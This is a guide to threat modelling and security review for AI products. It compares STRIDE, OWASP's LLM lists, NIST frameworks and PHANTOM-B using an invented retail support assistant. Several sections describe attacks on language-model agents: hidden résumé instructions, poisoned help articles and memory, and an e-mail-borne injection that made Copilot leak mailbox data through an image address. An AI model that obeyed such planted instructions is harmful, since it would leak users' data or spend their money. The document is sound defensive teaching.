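# Using AI risk frameworks in product threat modelling and security review

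## Threat modelling, security review and AI risk frameworks

Threat modelling is a structured way for a software team to ask what it is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it and whether it did that work well. Much of the practice took shape at Microsoft from about 1999, as the security consultant Adam Shostack recounts in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Threat modelling is usually one step of a security review, an organisation's whole workflow from intake through design review and testing to the release decision and later re-review.

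An AI risk framework is any published scheme for identifying or managing the risks of AI systems. These schemes do different jobs. A governance framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, sets out organisational duties and outcomes. A threat catalogue, such as MITRE ATLAS or the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the non-profit OWASP, lists ways attackers abuse AI systems and ways the systems fail. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) A prompt list, such as the long-established STRIDE or the newer PHANTOM-B, is a short set of questions that helps a team think of threats. Catalogues and prompt lists help a team work out what can go wrong, while governance frameworks relate more to who must review a product and who may approve it.

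The examples that follow use one invented product, a retailer's support assistant. It calls a hosted model, reads customer e-mails, help articles and order records, issues refunds of up to $200, sends e-mail and handles 50,000 conversations a day. All its figures are illustrative. The basics are easier to see without AI, so a second example uses the same retailer's web page for changing a delivery address.

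### The four questions

Shostack deliberately keeps the wording of his questions fixed. The first is "What are we working on?" He rejects "building" because it can lead a team to analyse everything it has ever built, including parts that are hard to change. For the address page, the answer is the page, the code behind it and the customer database.

The question "What can go wrong?" is worded without the term "threat" so that executives and engineers can both answer it without arguing over terms. One answer here is that a thief could send somebody else's parcel to his own address.

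A team can answer the third question, "What are we going to do about it?", by mitigating the risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. The retailer might mitigate the risk by e-mailing the customer after every change of address, or eliminate this route by forbidding changes once an order exists, though that would be less convenient.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?" Shostack first meant this as a mechanical check of whether a diagram existed and whether the team had found threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. He later widened it to include whether the work was effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners that includes Shostack, asks instead about a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this wording suits beginners, but objects that "enough" is hard to define.

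### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Most teams answer the first question with a data flow diagram. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) describes a version with four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges), and data flows (the arrows connecting them). On the retailer's diagram, the web application is a process and the customer database is a data store. The customer and the warehouse system, which reads the addresses, are interactors.

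Leaving out that last reader is a common mistake. In Hernan and colleagues' first diagram of a system that gathers sales figures, data flowed into a database that nobody read. The customer had never mentioned the readers. They belong in the diagram even though a designer might call them out of scope, because anyone who can read the database can leak it.

A trust boundary is a line in the diagram, usually dashed or dotted, where data or control passes between parties that the team trusts differently. One runs between the customer's browser and the retailer's web application, so the application must check who is calling and validate whatever arrives. The application cannot rely on checks in the browser. If a script there rejects malformed postcodes, an attacker can skip the page and send a request straight to the server.

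STRIDE then gives six kinds of threat to look for. The categories in the table follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and Hernan and colleagues pair each one with the security property it violates. All the examples are about the address page.

| Category | Property at stake | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A thief signs in with a customer's stolen password |
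| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | An insider edits an address directly in the database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies having changed the address, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing data to people with no right to it | Altering a number in the page's link shows a stranger's home address |
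| Denial of service | Availability | Making a service unusable | A flood of requests takes the page down in the week before Christmas |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining rights that nobody granted | A customer reaches the staff screen that edits any account |

Hernan and colleagues check processes against all six categories, data stores and data flows only against tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors only against spoofing and repudiation. This gives the team a finite list of things to check for each element of the diagram. While teaching the method inside Microsoft, Shostack reported that teams did much better with this structure than when he simply asked them to brainstorm.

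Identifying a threat matters more than choosing its STRIDE category. Deleting a salesperson's machine from the list of approved systems could count as tampering or as denial of service, and Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying about which. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it can miss design flaws that a team finds only by thinking like an attacker and questioning its own assumptions.

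### The stages of a security review

Companies arrange their reviews differently, and few publish the details. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, has published a draft *Security Review Framework*. The company is still trying it out in a dry run, but the draft shows the stages of a review clearly.

**Intake** decides whether a product needs a review and how deep it should go. GitLab's draft starts with twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature handles personal data or adds a data store, and the answers determine which security team takes part. The product team then scores the feature. On the application security scale, the retailer's address page would get 4 for direct access to personal data, 4 for being open to every signed-in customer, 2 for a change inside the existing application, 3 for being a new feature and 0 for the lowest launch tier. The total of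 13 falls in the "high" band (12 to 14), so security engineers would review it. For scores below 12, the product team works through checklists and runs automated scans itself. Intake produces a record of the answers, the score and the name of the reviewing team.

Most threat modelling happens during design review. Microsoft's guidance suggests a meeting of at least two hours with a notetaker, with the first hour spent agreeing on how the system works and the second on threats and mitigations. The record consists of the diagram and a list of findings, each of which is a specific threat or weakness with a rating and a required response. According to Microsoft, a well-written threat identifies the attacker, any preconditions, what the attacker does and the consequences for assets and users. For example, "A thief who has a customer's password redirects an unshipped order, and the customer loses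 the goods" meets this standard, unlike "Account takeover risk".

Each finding then becomes a work item in the engineering team's tracking system. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* also calls for a directly responsible individual and a due date. That individual is a finding owner only if they have both the duty and the means to resolve the finding.

**Testing** checks whether the controls work. Reviewers read the code, run scanners over it, probe the running application and try to break in. They use the threat model as a first list of things to try. In its *Application Security Review Process*, which it uses while the newer framework remains a draft, GitLab asks reviewers of code changes to record what they covered, the steps they took, their concerns and their conclusions. The note on coverage is easily skipped, but without it a later reader cannot tell whether reviewers found no problems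 in an area or never examined it.

At the **release decision**, someone weighs the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. The product may ship, wait for a fix, or ship under a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by someone with the authority to accept the risk. P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply-chain risk, calls for a record of each exception or design trade-off and a plan to reduce the risk (*G.5.2 Track security risks and decisions*). Reviews differ in whether they can stop a release. GitLab's current review cannot, because code changes need no security approval and development continues while the review runs. GitLab plans mandatory reviews in its draft framework but has not yet written the procedure for exceptions.

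**Re-review** is needed because products change. GitLab tells its teams that a review does not certify an application as secure and may continue as the application evolves. Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218* reproduces NIST's advice to review security requirements at least once a year, or sooner after a major vulnerability or incident, and to revisit approved exceptions periodically. A useful re-review produces an updated threat model and a new decision on every exception still open.

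### The parts of an AI product

The support assistant is mostly ordinary code wrapped around a model. The model, which its developer trained on large amounts of text, is a program that takes in text and produces text. The retailer's code calls a copy running on the provider's servers. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) describes such a model as essentially stateless, so information carries over between calls only if the surrounding code stores it.

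So for every reply, that code has to assemble the context, which is everything the model reads. The assistant's context holds the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's e-mail, the conversation so far, the order record and perhaps two or three help articles. Retrieval finds those articles by searching a store of documents, then copies the closest matches into the context. Memory is text that the system saves from one conversation and places in the context of a later one, so the assistant could recall in March what a customer complained about in January.

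Tools are functions that a model can call, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an e-mail. The model writes out the tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software around the model runs the function. The support assistant is an agent, meaning a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

Each of these parts gives an attacker a possible way in. In a post on its Secure Development Lifecycle, Microsoft (2026) lists prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and external APIs as entry points for unsafe input, compared with the single form on the address page.

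### Prompt injection, data poisoning and excessive agency

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads, such as a document. Microsoft gives the example of job applicants who hide a line of white type on a white résumé, telling any AI that summarises it to call the candidate an excellent fit.

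Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by corrupting the data it trains on or retrieves from. Microsoft imagines an attacker who poisons a login model until it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as a skeleton key. The retailer does not train its own model, so its help articles are the more immediate target.

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. For example, if an assistant only needs to refund the order under discussion, a tool that could refund any order to any bank card would be excessive.

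SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that all three threats appear in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list. Prompt injection ranks first, though a separate SC Media report (2026) notes that few actual incidents are known. The ranking reflects practitioners' concern more than the number of attacks.

### What AI changes in the method

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, guidance from 2026, names three properties that strain the usual way of threat modelling.

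The same input can produce different answers, and behaviour also shifts with language, dialect and context, so a team has to consider a range of outcomes instead of tracing a single path through the code. If the assistant issued a wrong refund in one conversation out of 10,000, it would issue about five wrong refunds a day across 50,000 daily conversations, but a tester who tried a hundred conversations would very probably see none.

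A language model receives instructions and data in one input stream, so it may follow text that was meant only as data. If a customer types "delete all accounts" into the address page of a properly written database application, the software stores those words as an address. Programmers can guarantee this because they can send the database the command and the customer's text separately. An expert quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains that a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far, and that there may therefore never be a complete fix. Developers can label outside text as data or train models to give it less weight. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such measures as an overlay on a technology that does not itself distinguish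 instructions from data. It recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with authority that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

The retailer trusts its own instructions but not a stranger's e-mail, so the diagram needs a trust boundary between them. However, both end up in the same context, and nothing inside the model reliably enforces that boundary. Microsoft therefore treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary.

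Tools and memory extend the effects of an attack. Tricking a chatbot produces bad text, but tricking an agent with tools can cause it to send money, and the result of one action may trigger the next. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes attacks in which a system stores malicious instructions, recalls them later and carries them out, so the harm may occur in a conversation the attacker took no part in.

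### What stays the same

Microsoft's publications disagree on how much AI changes security. In its post on the development lifecycle, Microsoft claims that AI systems collapse the clear trust boundaries of conventional software. Two months later, it advised security chiefs that AI is software and raises the same basic concerns about access and data leakage. The second view fits far more of the support assistant's diagram, because the only trust boundary that fails is the one inside the model's context. The order database still sits behind a login, the payment service can still reject a request, and every STRIDE example from the address page has a counterpart in the assistant's ordinary code.

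Existing security principles are also enough for access control. Microsoft recommends giving an agent its own identity and only the access its job requires, and having deterministic, non-AI code make every access decision. It extends the rule of least privilege to "least agency", which means giving the agent no capabilities, programming interfaces or screens beyond what the task requires.

Some of the claimed contrasts are too strong. In 2006, Hernan and colleagues told readers to repeat the analysis until they were comfortable with the remaining threats, and admitted that nobody could prove a design secure. Yet the three-property guidance says traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. The same guidance calls AI behaviour "adaptive and evolving", but a hosted model does not learn from the retailer's customers as they write to it. It behaves differently when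 the provider updates it or when the context changes, and a review team can watch for both.

In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy says the four questions carry over unchanged. She works for Shostack's consultancy, which sells threat-modelling training, so she has an interest in that conclusion. Her more specific complaint, drawn from work with clients, is that engineers spend an afternoon on an AI threat catalogue and keep arriving at threats they had already found with STRIDE.

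## Choosing a framework and cutting it to a working list

Governance frameworks, threat catalogues and prompt lists are not interchangeable in a threat model. Governance frameworks list very few attacks, and a team that works through a whole threat catalogue may spend much of its time on threats that its ordinary review already covers.

### What governance frameworks supply

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) began with an act of Congress in 2020. NIST published it in January 2023 after 18 months of drafting, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). It has four functions. Govern means building a culture of risk management, Map means recognising the context and its risks, Measure means assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage means ranking and acting on them. Threat modelling for the support assistant would belong mostly to Map, and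 the release decision to Manage.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises NIST's AI RMF, the EU AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for calling on organisations to assess risk without prescribing how. NIST also sets no tolerable level of risk, as *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out, so the retailer has to decide for itself whether five wrong refunds a day are acceptable. NIST's framework is voluntary, and its strongest recommendation is that companies should stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, for instance because it is already causing severe harm.

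A second NIST document, AI 600-1, covers generative AI and sets out twelve risk areas. This makes it more useful to a threat-modelling team, though more as a check on finished work than as a source of threats. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, shows how such a check works. It compares each of the twelve areas with its own categories and reports that seven are covered directly, four partly and one, intellectual property, not at all. Starting from the taxonomy's categories and looking for matches in NIST's would not have revealed that gap.

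Some organisations use governance frameworks as if they were security guides. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure how exposed this leaves them. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents line by line: the AI RMF, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They logged a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, then rated each concern for probability (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4). Four industry experts checked a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious, and a concern passed if at least three of them agreed with it.

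The audit produced 136 concerns: 78 about the NIST framework, 30 about the ICO toolkit and 28 about ALTAI. The figures most likely to be quoted are the "compliance-security gap" percentages, which are 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO. Each is the share of the auditors' own concerns about a framework that they rated high or extremely high. Madhavan and colleagues instead describe the percentages as the share of risks or high-risk concerns that each framework leaves unaddressed. The percentages cannot show how much of AI security a framework covers, because the auditors logged only problems and had no count of the risks it handles well.

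The percentages also don't match the study's own counts, which rate 49 of the 78 NIST concerns as high or extremely high, along with 19 of the 30 for the ICO and 17 of the 28 for ALTAI. Those shares are all between 61% and 63%, too close to support the study's ranking of the three frameworks. One table in the study also swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the small expert panel, the subjective ratings and the lack of any check for concerns the auditors missed. They also acknowledge that the ICO and the EU didn't write their documents as security standards.

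The individual concerns are more useful than the scores. Two-thirds of those about the NIST framework came from under-defined processes or ambiguous wording. For example, the framework doesn't define "acceptable limits" or give a frequency for "regular tracking". A review team can fill in these details itself. The retailer might write down how many wrong refunds in a day would make it switch off the refund tool, and who counts them.

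### The threat catalogues

A team can choose from several catalogues. MITRE ATLAS describes attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional networks. NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning and defines the terms for them. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a set of risks for engineers who build with models. OWASP publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition dates from August 2026, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025.

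OWASP's LLM list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application. Risks belong on its agentic list once the model acts, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads on this distinction. The support assistant is a component of an application but also issues refunds and sends e-mail, so its team needs both lists.

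The LLM list contains these ten entries. The last column follows DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), which describes how OWASP arranges the entries in three rings: entry points where an attack begins, amplifiers that carry it further, and impacts at the centre.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | Meaning | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Entry point |
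| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data | Impact |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | Amplifier |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, library or other outside component is untrustworthy | Entry point |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model itself | Entry point |
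| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts capacity or runs up costs | Impact |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a decision or action | Impact |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract instructions, tool descriptions or other text the model reads | Amplifier |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index behind retrieval has flaws | Amplifier |
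| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Amplifier |

The rings explain why teams often write up the same finding more than once. Suppose a customer's e-mail tricks the assistant into sending out somebody else's order record. A team going down the list could log this three times, under prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure. These are the entry point, amplifier and impact of a single attack, so the team should record them as one finding.

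### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its project leads built programs to sort the incident records into categories, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail for the programs to classify. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the project had enough data to consider in its decision for the first time in three years.

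The vote still counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project leads wanted the list to remain based on consensus, and Help Net Security quotes them as saying that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement. OWASP's own announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents. The exact counts come from press coverage and from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post that quotes the document at length. Invicti sells application security testing.

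The vote and the incident data differed most on two entries. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it rose two places to seventh in the combined ranking.

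On misinformation, OWASP points out that a model's output now drives decisions and tool calls, and that wrong answers lead to wrong actions more often than voters assumed. Invicti guesses that voters underestimated the risk because many teams still judge it by how people used language models in the past. The support assistant is one of the newer systems, so if its model wrongly concludes that an order qualifies for a refund, the company pays it without anyone having read the answer. The choice of sources may also have contributed, since a database of AI harms will include wrong answers that hurt somebody even without an attacker, and many security practitioners may not consider those security incidents.

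OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection attacks to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. The count would then understate the risk. This is surely right in part, since an attack blocked by a filter leaves no public trace. But the explanation doesn't fit well with other descriptions of the defences, which imply that a fair number of attacks should get through. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) calls injection "currently unsolvable" and describes the best available defences as probabilistic. OWASP advises teams to assume that the model will be fooled, and Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route.

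OWASP could answer that the defences around the model are what matter. If an assistant can refund only the order under discussion, an attack that fools it leaves little to report. The argument would then hold for well-designed systems, but not for the assistants that many companies have been rushing into production. Sensitive information disclosure is also a difficulty for the argument, because companies spend heavily on preventing leaks too, yet that entry ranks high in both the vote and the incident record.

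The count could be low even if the defences are weak. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named products, so an attack on one retailer's private assistant may never appear in them. Classification could also lower the count. When injection leads to a leak, the victim notices and reports the leak, and a classifier might well file the record under disclosure.

The incident count isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. To test whether defences are keeping the count low, someone would have to use companies' own logs to compare attempted and successful injections at companies with strong and weak defences. Without that comparison, any count can be used to defend the top ranking, since even a low one can be credited to the effort spent on defences. Invicti concludes that low counts mean the defences are working, but the evidence doesn't show this.

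The 75/25 split does not obviously produce the published order. If OWASP had simply averaged ranks with those weights, prompt injection would have scored 3.5 at best, because it came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data. Disclosure, if it came second in both, would have scored 2 and ranked first. Injection's lead therefore probably reflects a wide margin in the vote or a judgement by the project leads. A product team should not read much into the difference between neighbouring ranks. The retailer's better reason for keeping prompt injection on its list is that its diagram shows strangers' e-mails reaching a model that can spend money.

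### The mappings to other frameworks

The 2025 edition linked to other frameworks under each entry. In 2026 OWASP replaced those links with a single appendix that maps all ten entries to nine frameworks and names the version of each. Three are from MITRE (ATLAS, ATT&CK and the CWE catalogue of software weakness types), two are from NIST (the AI RMF and AI 600-1), and three are OWASP's own (its agentic list, its guidance on data security for generative AI, and its scoring system, AIVSS). The ninth is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. OWASP (2026) then published a separate crosswalk of industry frameworks in September.

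If the retailer's engineers record a finding under prompt injection, its compliance staff can use the appendix to look up where that sits in the NIST framework, without asking the engineers to fill in a second form. But the mapping starts from OWASP's ten entries, so it has the weakness the Eticas developers described. A threat that OWASP left out won't appear in any of the nine columns, so a fully mapped list can still be incomplete.

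### PHANTOM-B and the complaints behind it

In *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of Shostack's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Shostack + Associates argues that the existing catalogues take a lot of training to use. It also says that many of the findings they produce are academic, give the team nothing to act on, or repeat what the team already had. Dandy also complained about the repetition. The firm gives no figures for training hours or duplicated findings.

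The firm published its alternative, PHANTOM-B, in July 2026. The name stands for eight prompts that apply only to the parts of a system that contain or call a language model, while STRIDE still covers the whole system. Shostack warns that a team may find a valid threat that doesn't fit neatly under any of the eight. He left out controls because he thinks other works cover them well enough and that controls change faster than threats.

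The first item is prompt injection. The second is hallucination, which covers output that contradicts facts, mathematics or common sense, such as an invented returns policy. Anthropomorphisation is the error users and designers make when they credit the model with intentions or a conscience. A developer makes this error by writing "never refund more than $200" in the assistant's instructions and treating that sentence as a control. Non-explainability means that it is hard to say why the model produced a given answer. If a customer disputes a refusal, the retailer can ask the model for its reasons, but the model will only generate a plausible explanation.

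Training issues include deliberate poisoning and bad data included by accident. Over-reliance means letting the model's output take effect without enough oversight, and excessive agency would come up under this prompt. Missing security engineering is a catch-all for the ordinary security work that a team in a hurry skips. The last prompt, biases, covers whether the model treats groups of people differently and whether that is acceptable, or even legal, in this use.

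Half of the items in PHANTOM-B involve no attacker, which makes it broader than most security lists. Some security teams will object that hallucination and bias are not their responsibility. OWASP's incident data give some support to Shostack's decision to include them, since misinformation was a much bigger problem in the recorded incidents than in the vote.

The paper also compares PHANTOM-B with competing tools. In the table, BIML is the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which publishes an architectural risk analysis of language models, and the AI Exchange is another OWASP project. "Uniqueness" is how much the threats a tool lists differ from those that existing security methods already identify.

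| Tool | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Detail | Uniqueness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | Low | High | LLM users |
| OWASP Top 10 | Low | Medium | High | Low | Developers |
| Google SAIF | Medium | Low | High | High | LLM engineers |
| AI Exchange | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Data scientists |
| MITRE ATLAS | High | High | High | Medium | LLM users |
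| BIML | High | High | High | High | LLM trainers |
| MAESTRO | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

Shostack is rating his own tool here, and PHANTOM-B comes out best or joint best in every column except detail. He describes no test behind the ratings, and at least one depends on similarity to his own method. He rates the effort of learning MAESTRO "very high" because it does not follow his four questions. OWASP's low mark for uniqueness is better justified, because sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage are, as Shostack points out, both cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. He was referring to the 2025 edition, but the same criticism applies to the broader "hidden context exposure" in the 2026 edition.

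He suggests choosing by trying the tool, which is reasonable because it is free and fits on a wallet card. A team that wants better evidence than his table could have two groups of engineers review the same diagram, one using PHANTOM-B and the other the OWASP list, then count the distinct findings each group fixes.

### What a longer catalogue adds

A short prompt only helps people who already know what to look for. An engineer who has read about instructions hidden in an image will answer "How could someone prompt inject?" well, but one who thinks only of the chat box will answer it poorly without the detail that Shostack leaves out. For example, OWASP's entry on output handling now mentions programs that automatically fetch an outside resource, such as a picture, when it appears in a model's output. Few teams given only the phrase "missing security engineering" would realise that an attacker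 could use this to smuggle customer data out in the picture's address.

Some threats, such as unbounded consumption, have no obvious place among the eight prompts. STRIDE's denial of service comes close, but an attacker can run up a large bill while the service keeps working. Suppose an ordinary conversation costs the retailer two cents in model fees and a crafted one costs a dollar. A thousand crafted conversations would double the cost of a day with 50,000 ordinary ones. A limit on the number of requests would do little to stop them, so OWASP recommends controls that count tokens and cap spending.

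RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, more than a short checklist can hold. Most are fundamentally unlike traditional software flaws. Many arise from how a model learns or from the make-up of its data, and developers can only partly patch them. A catalogue built around such weaknesses would overlap very little with STRIDE, which is a fair reply to the objection that it duplicates STRIDE.

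It is a weaker reply to the complaint about findings nobody can act on. A company that calls a hosted model cannot change the provider's training data or the trade-offs its engineers made. Shostack's own list includes training issues, and he suggests that callers use what they know of them when selecting a model, which is about as much as the retailer can do. Whether a long catalogue is worth the effort depends heavily on how much of the model a team controls, so the team should consider that first when choosing a framework.

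### Cutting the list for the support assistant

A team that trains or fine-tunes a model controls the training data and the resulting model, so it has the most to check and good reason to work through the BIML analysis, NIST AI 100-2 and the RAND classes. A team that hosts a model somebody else trained can skip much of that, but it must ask where the downloaded model came from and who can alter the files on its servers. A team that only calls a provider's model can begin with the OWASP lists and PHANTOM-B. The retailer is in this last group, so it starts from OWASP's ten LLM entries.

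Next, the team removes entries that its ordinary review already covers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says AI is essentially software, so software security measures can be applied to it, with added guidance and some limitations. Because of those limitations, the team removes an entry only when someone can name the check that covers it. For the assistant, the team can remove the supply chain entry if the retailer already examines the model provider in its supplier review and the libraries in its dependency scans.

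Improper output handling can also come off the list if the code that displays replies and sends e-mail treats the model's text as untrusted input. Reviewers may assume the text is safe because it comes from the retailer's own system, so the entry stays unless someone can confirm that they test for this.

Merging related entries shortens the list further, leaving six entries from the original ten. Hidden context exposure joins sensitive information disclosure, since both concern what the assistant might reveal. Weaknesses in the search index join data poisoning, because for this product both concern the store of help articles. OWASP's agentic list adds memory, which also fits under data poisoning because it is another store the assistant reads from in later conversations. The agentic list's tool risks fit under excessive agency.

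The team then checks its list against PHANTOM-B. Prompt injection is already on the list, and hallucination matches misinformation. Over-reliance fits under excessive agency, training issues are part of choosing a provider, and the STRIDE pass over the rest of the diagram covers missing security engineering. Anthropomorphisation can serve as a warning against trusting written instructions when the team discusses controls. Non-explainability and bias are new, bringing the list to eight.

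| Topic | Question for the session | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Which outside text could steer the assistant? | OWASP 1 |
| Disclosure | Could a reply reveal another customer's order, or instructions that the retailer treats as secret? | OWASP 2 and 8 |
| Excessive agency | Which refunds and e-mails can the assistant send that its task never requires? | OWASP 3, agentic list |
| Poisoned stores | Who can change a help article or a saved memory, and how long would the change last? | OWASP 5 and 9, agentic list |
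| Consumption | What is the most expensive conversation a stranger could start? | OWASP 6 |
| Misinformation | Which wrong answers would turn into a refund or a promise to a customer? | OWASP 7 |
| Explanation | Could the retailer show why the assistant refused a refund? | PHANTOM-B |
| Bias | Do customers who write in poor English get worse treatment? | PHANTOM-B |

Eight questions fit into one session. Microsoft suggests a two-hour meeting, with the second hour for threats and mitigations, which leaves about seven minutes per question. That is tight, and it assumes the team has done its STRIDE pass over the ordinary code separately. If the list grew to fifteen, the last few questions would get hardly any attention, so it would be better to hold a second meeting or drop the questions that matter least for this product.

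After the session, one person can go through the longer documents, checking whether the team has a matching threat, or a reason for not having one, for each of NIST AI 600-1's twelve areas and each ATLAS technique. This takes one engineer an afternoon, whereas going through the full catalogue in the session would have taken the whole team that long. The engineer then brings any gaps back to the team as specific questions.

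The record should state the edition of every list the team used. OWASP numbers the entries in its LLM list by rank, and Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that only the top two kept their positions between the 2025 and 2026 editions. "LLM07", for example, changed from system prompt leakage to misinformation. An engineer given only the number could fix the wrong problem, so tickets should include the year, as in "LLM07:2026".

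The record should also list the struck entries, each with the check that was supposed to cover it, because they are easy to forget and the reasons for striking them can stop being true. For example, if the retailer later fine-tunes a model on its old customer conversations, the training entries it skipped will apply.

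## Finding the products that need review and drawing the system

The security team can apply the working list to the support assistant only if someone brings the assistant to them. A company that does security reviews usually already has an intake form, so the simplest way to find its AI products is to add a few questions to that form.

### The intake questions

The eight questions below are examples that a company can reword to suit its products. The questions about outside text, private access and outward effects come from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*. Meta argues that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent must have no more than two of these three properties in one session.

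| Topic | Question | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Does any part of the product, including bought-in software, use an AI model? | Yes |
| Outside text | Does the model read anything that people outside the company can write or change? | Yes, customers' e-mails |
| Private access | Can it reach personal data or internal systems? | Yes, order records |
| Outward effects | Can it change a record, spend money, send a message, or show links or pictures that load from elsewhere? | Yes, refunds and e-mail |
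| Unapproved action | Does any action take effect before a person approves it? | Yes, refunds of up to $200 and all e-mails |
| Memory | Does text from one conversation carry over into a later one? | Yes, a short summary |
| Own training | Does the company train or fine-tune the model? | No |
| Outside supplier | Does another company run the model? | Yes |

The words about links and pictures are there because a product can leak data even if it has no tool for sending it. *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's talk for the Troopers security conference, describes a flaw that Aim Labs researchers demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. The attacker sends an e-mail containing invisible instructions. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise recent e-mails, it follows the instructions and puts a picture in its reply, with private text from the mailbox hidden in the picture's web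 address. When the browser tries to load the picture, it sends that text to the attacker. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. A team building such a feature could truthfully have told its reviewers that the feature only reads and summarises.

The answers to the last two questions show whether the company trains, hosts or only calls its model. If both answers are no, the company is running a downloaded model itself. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, also uses this division.

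### Light, standard or deep

If a product uses a model, the security team can set the level of review by counting the yeses for outside text, private access and outward effects. None or one means a light review, two a standard review and three a deep one. One or more yeses for unapproved action, memory or own training raise the result by one level. An outside supplier doesn't change the level, but the team must also check that supplier. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires anyone who works with an external provider to make such a check.

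Memory raises the level because Meta's limit applies to a single session, and an agent with memory could combine all three properties across two sessions even if neither has all three alone. For example, it could read a stranger's e-mail on Monday, without access to private data, and save a note about it. On Thursday it could act on that note in a session that does have access to private data.

Unapproved action counts separately because Meta's rule covers only prompt injection. An agent that reads nothing from outsiders can still misread a policy and pay the wrong people.

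In a light review, the product team answers the working list's eight questions in writing and a security engineer reads the answers. A standard review adds the threat-modelling session. A deep review adds a second session, and someone outside the team tries to break the product before release. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills for AI systems generally, but few companies could afford them for every small feature. Microsoft advises prioritizing the most critical scenarios and assets for human-led reviews.

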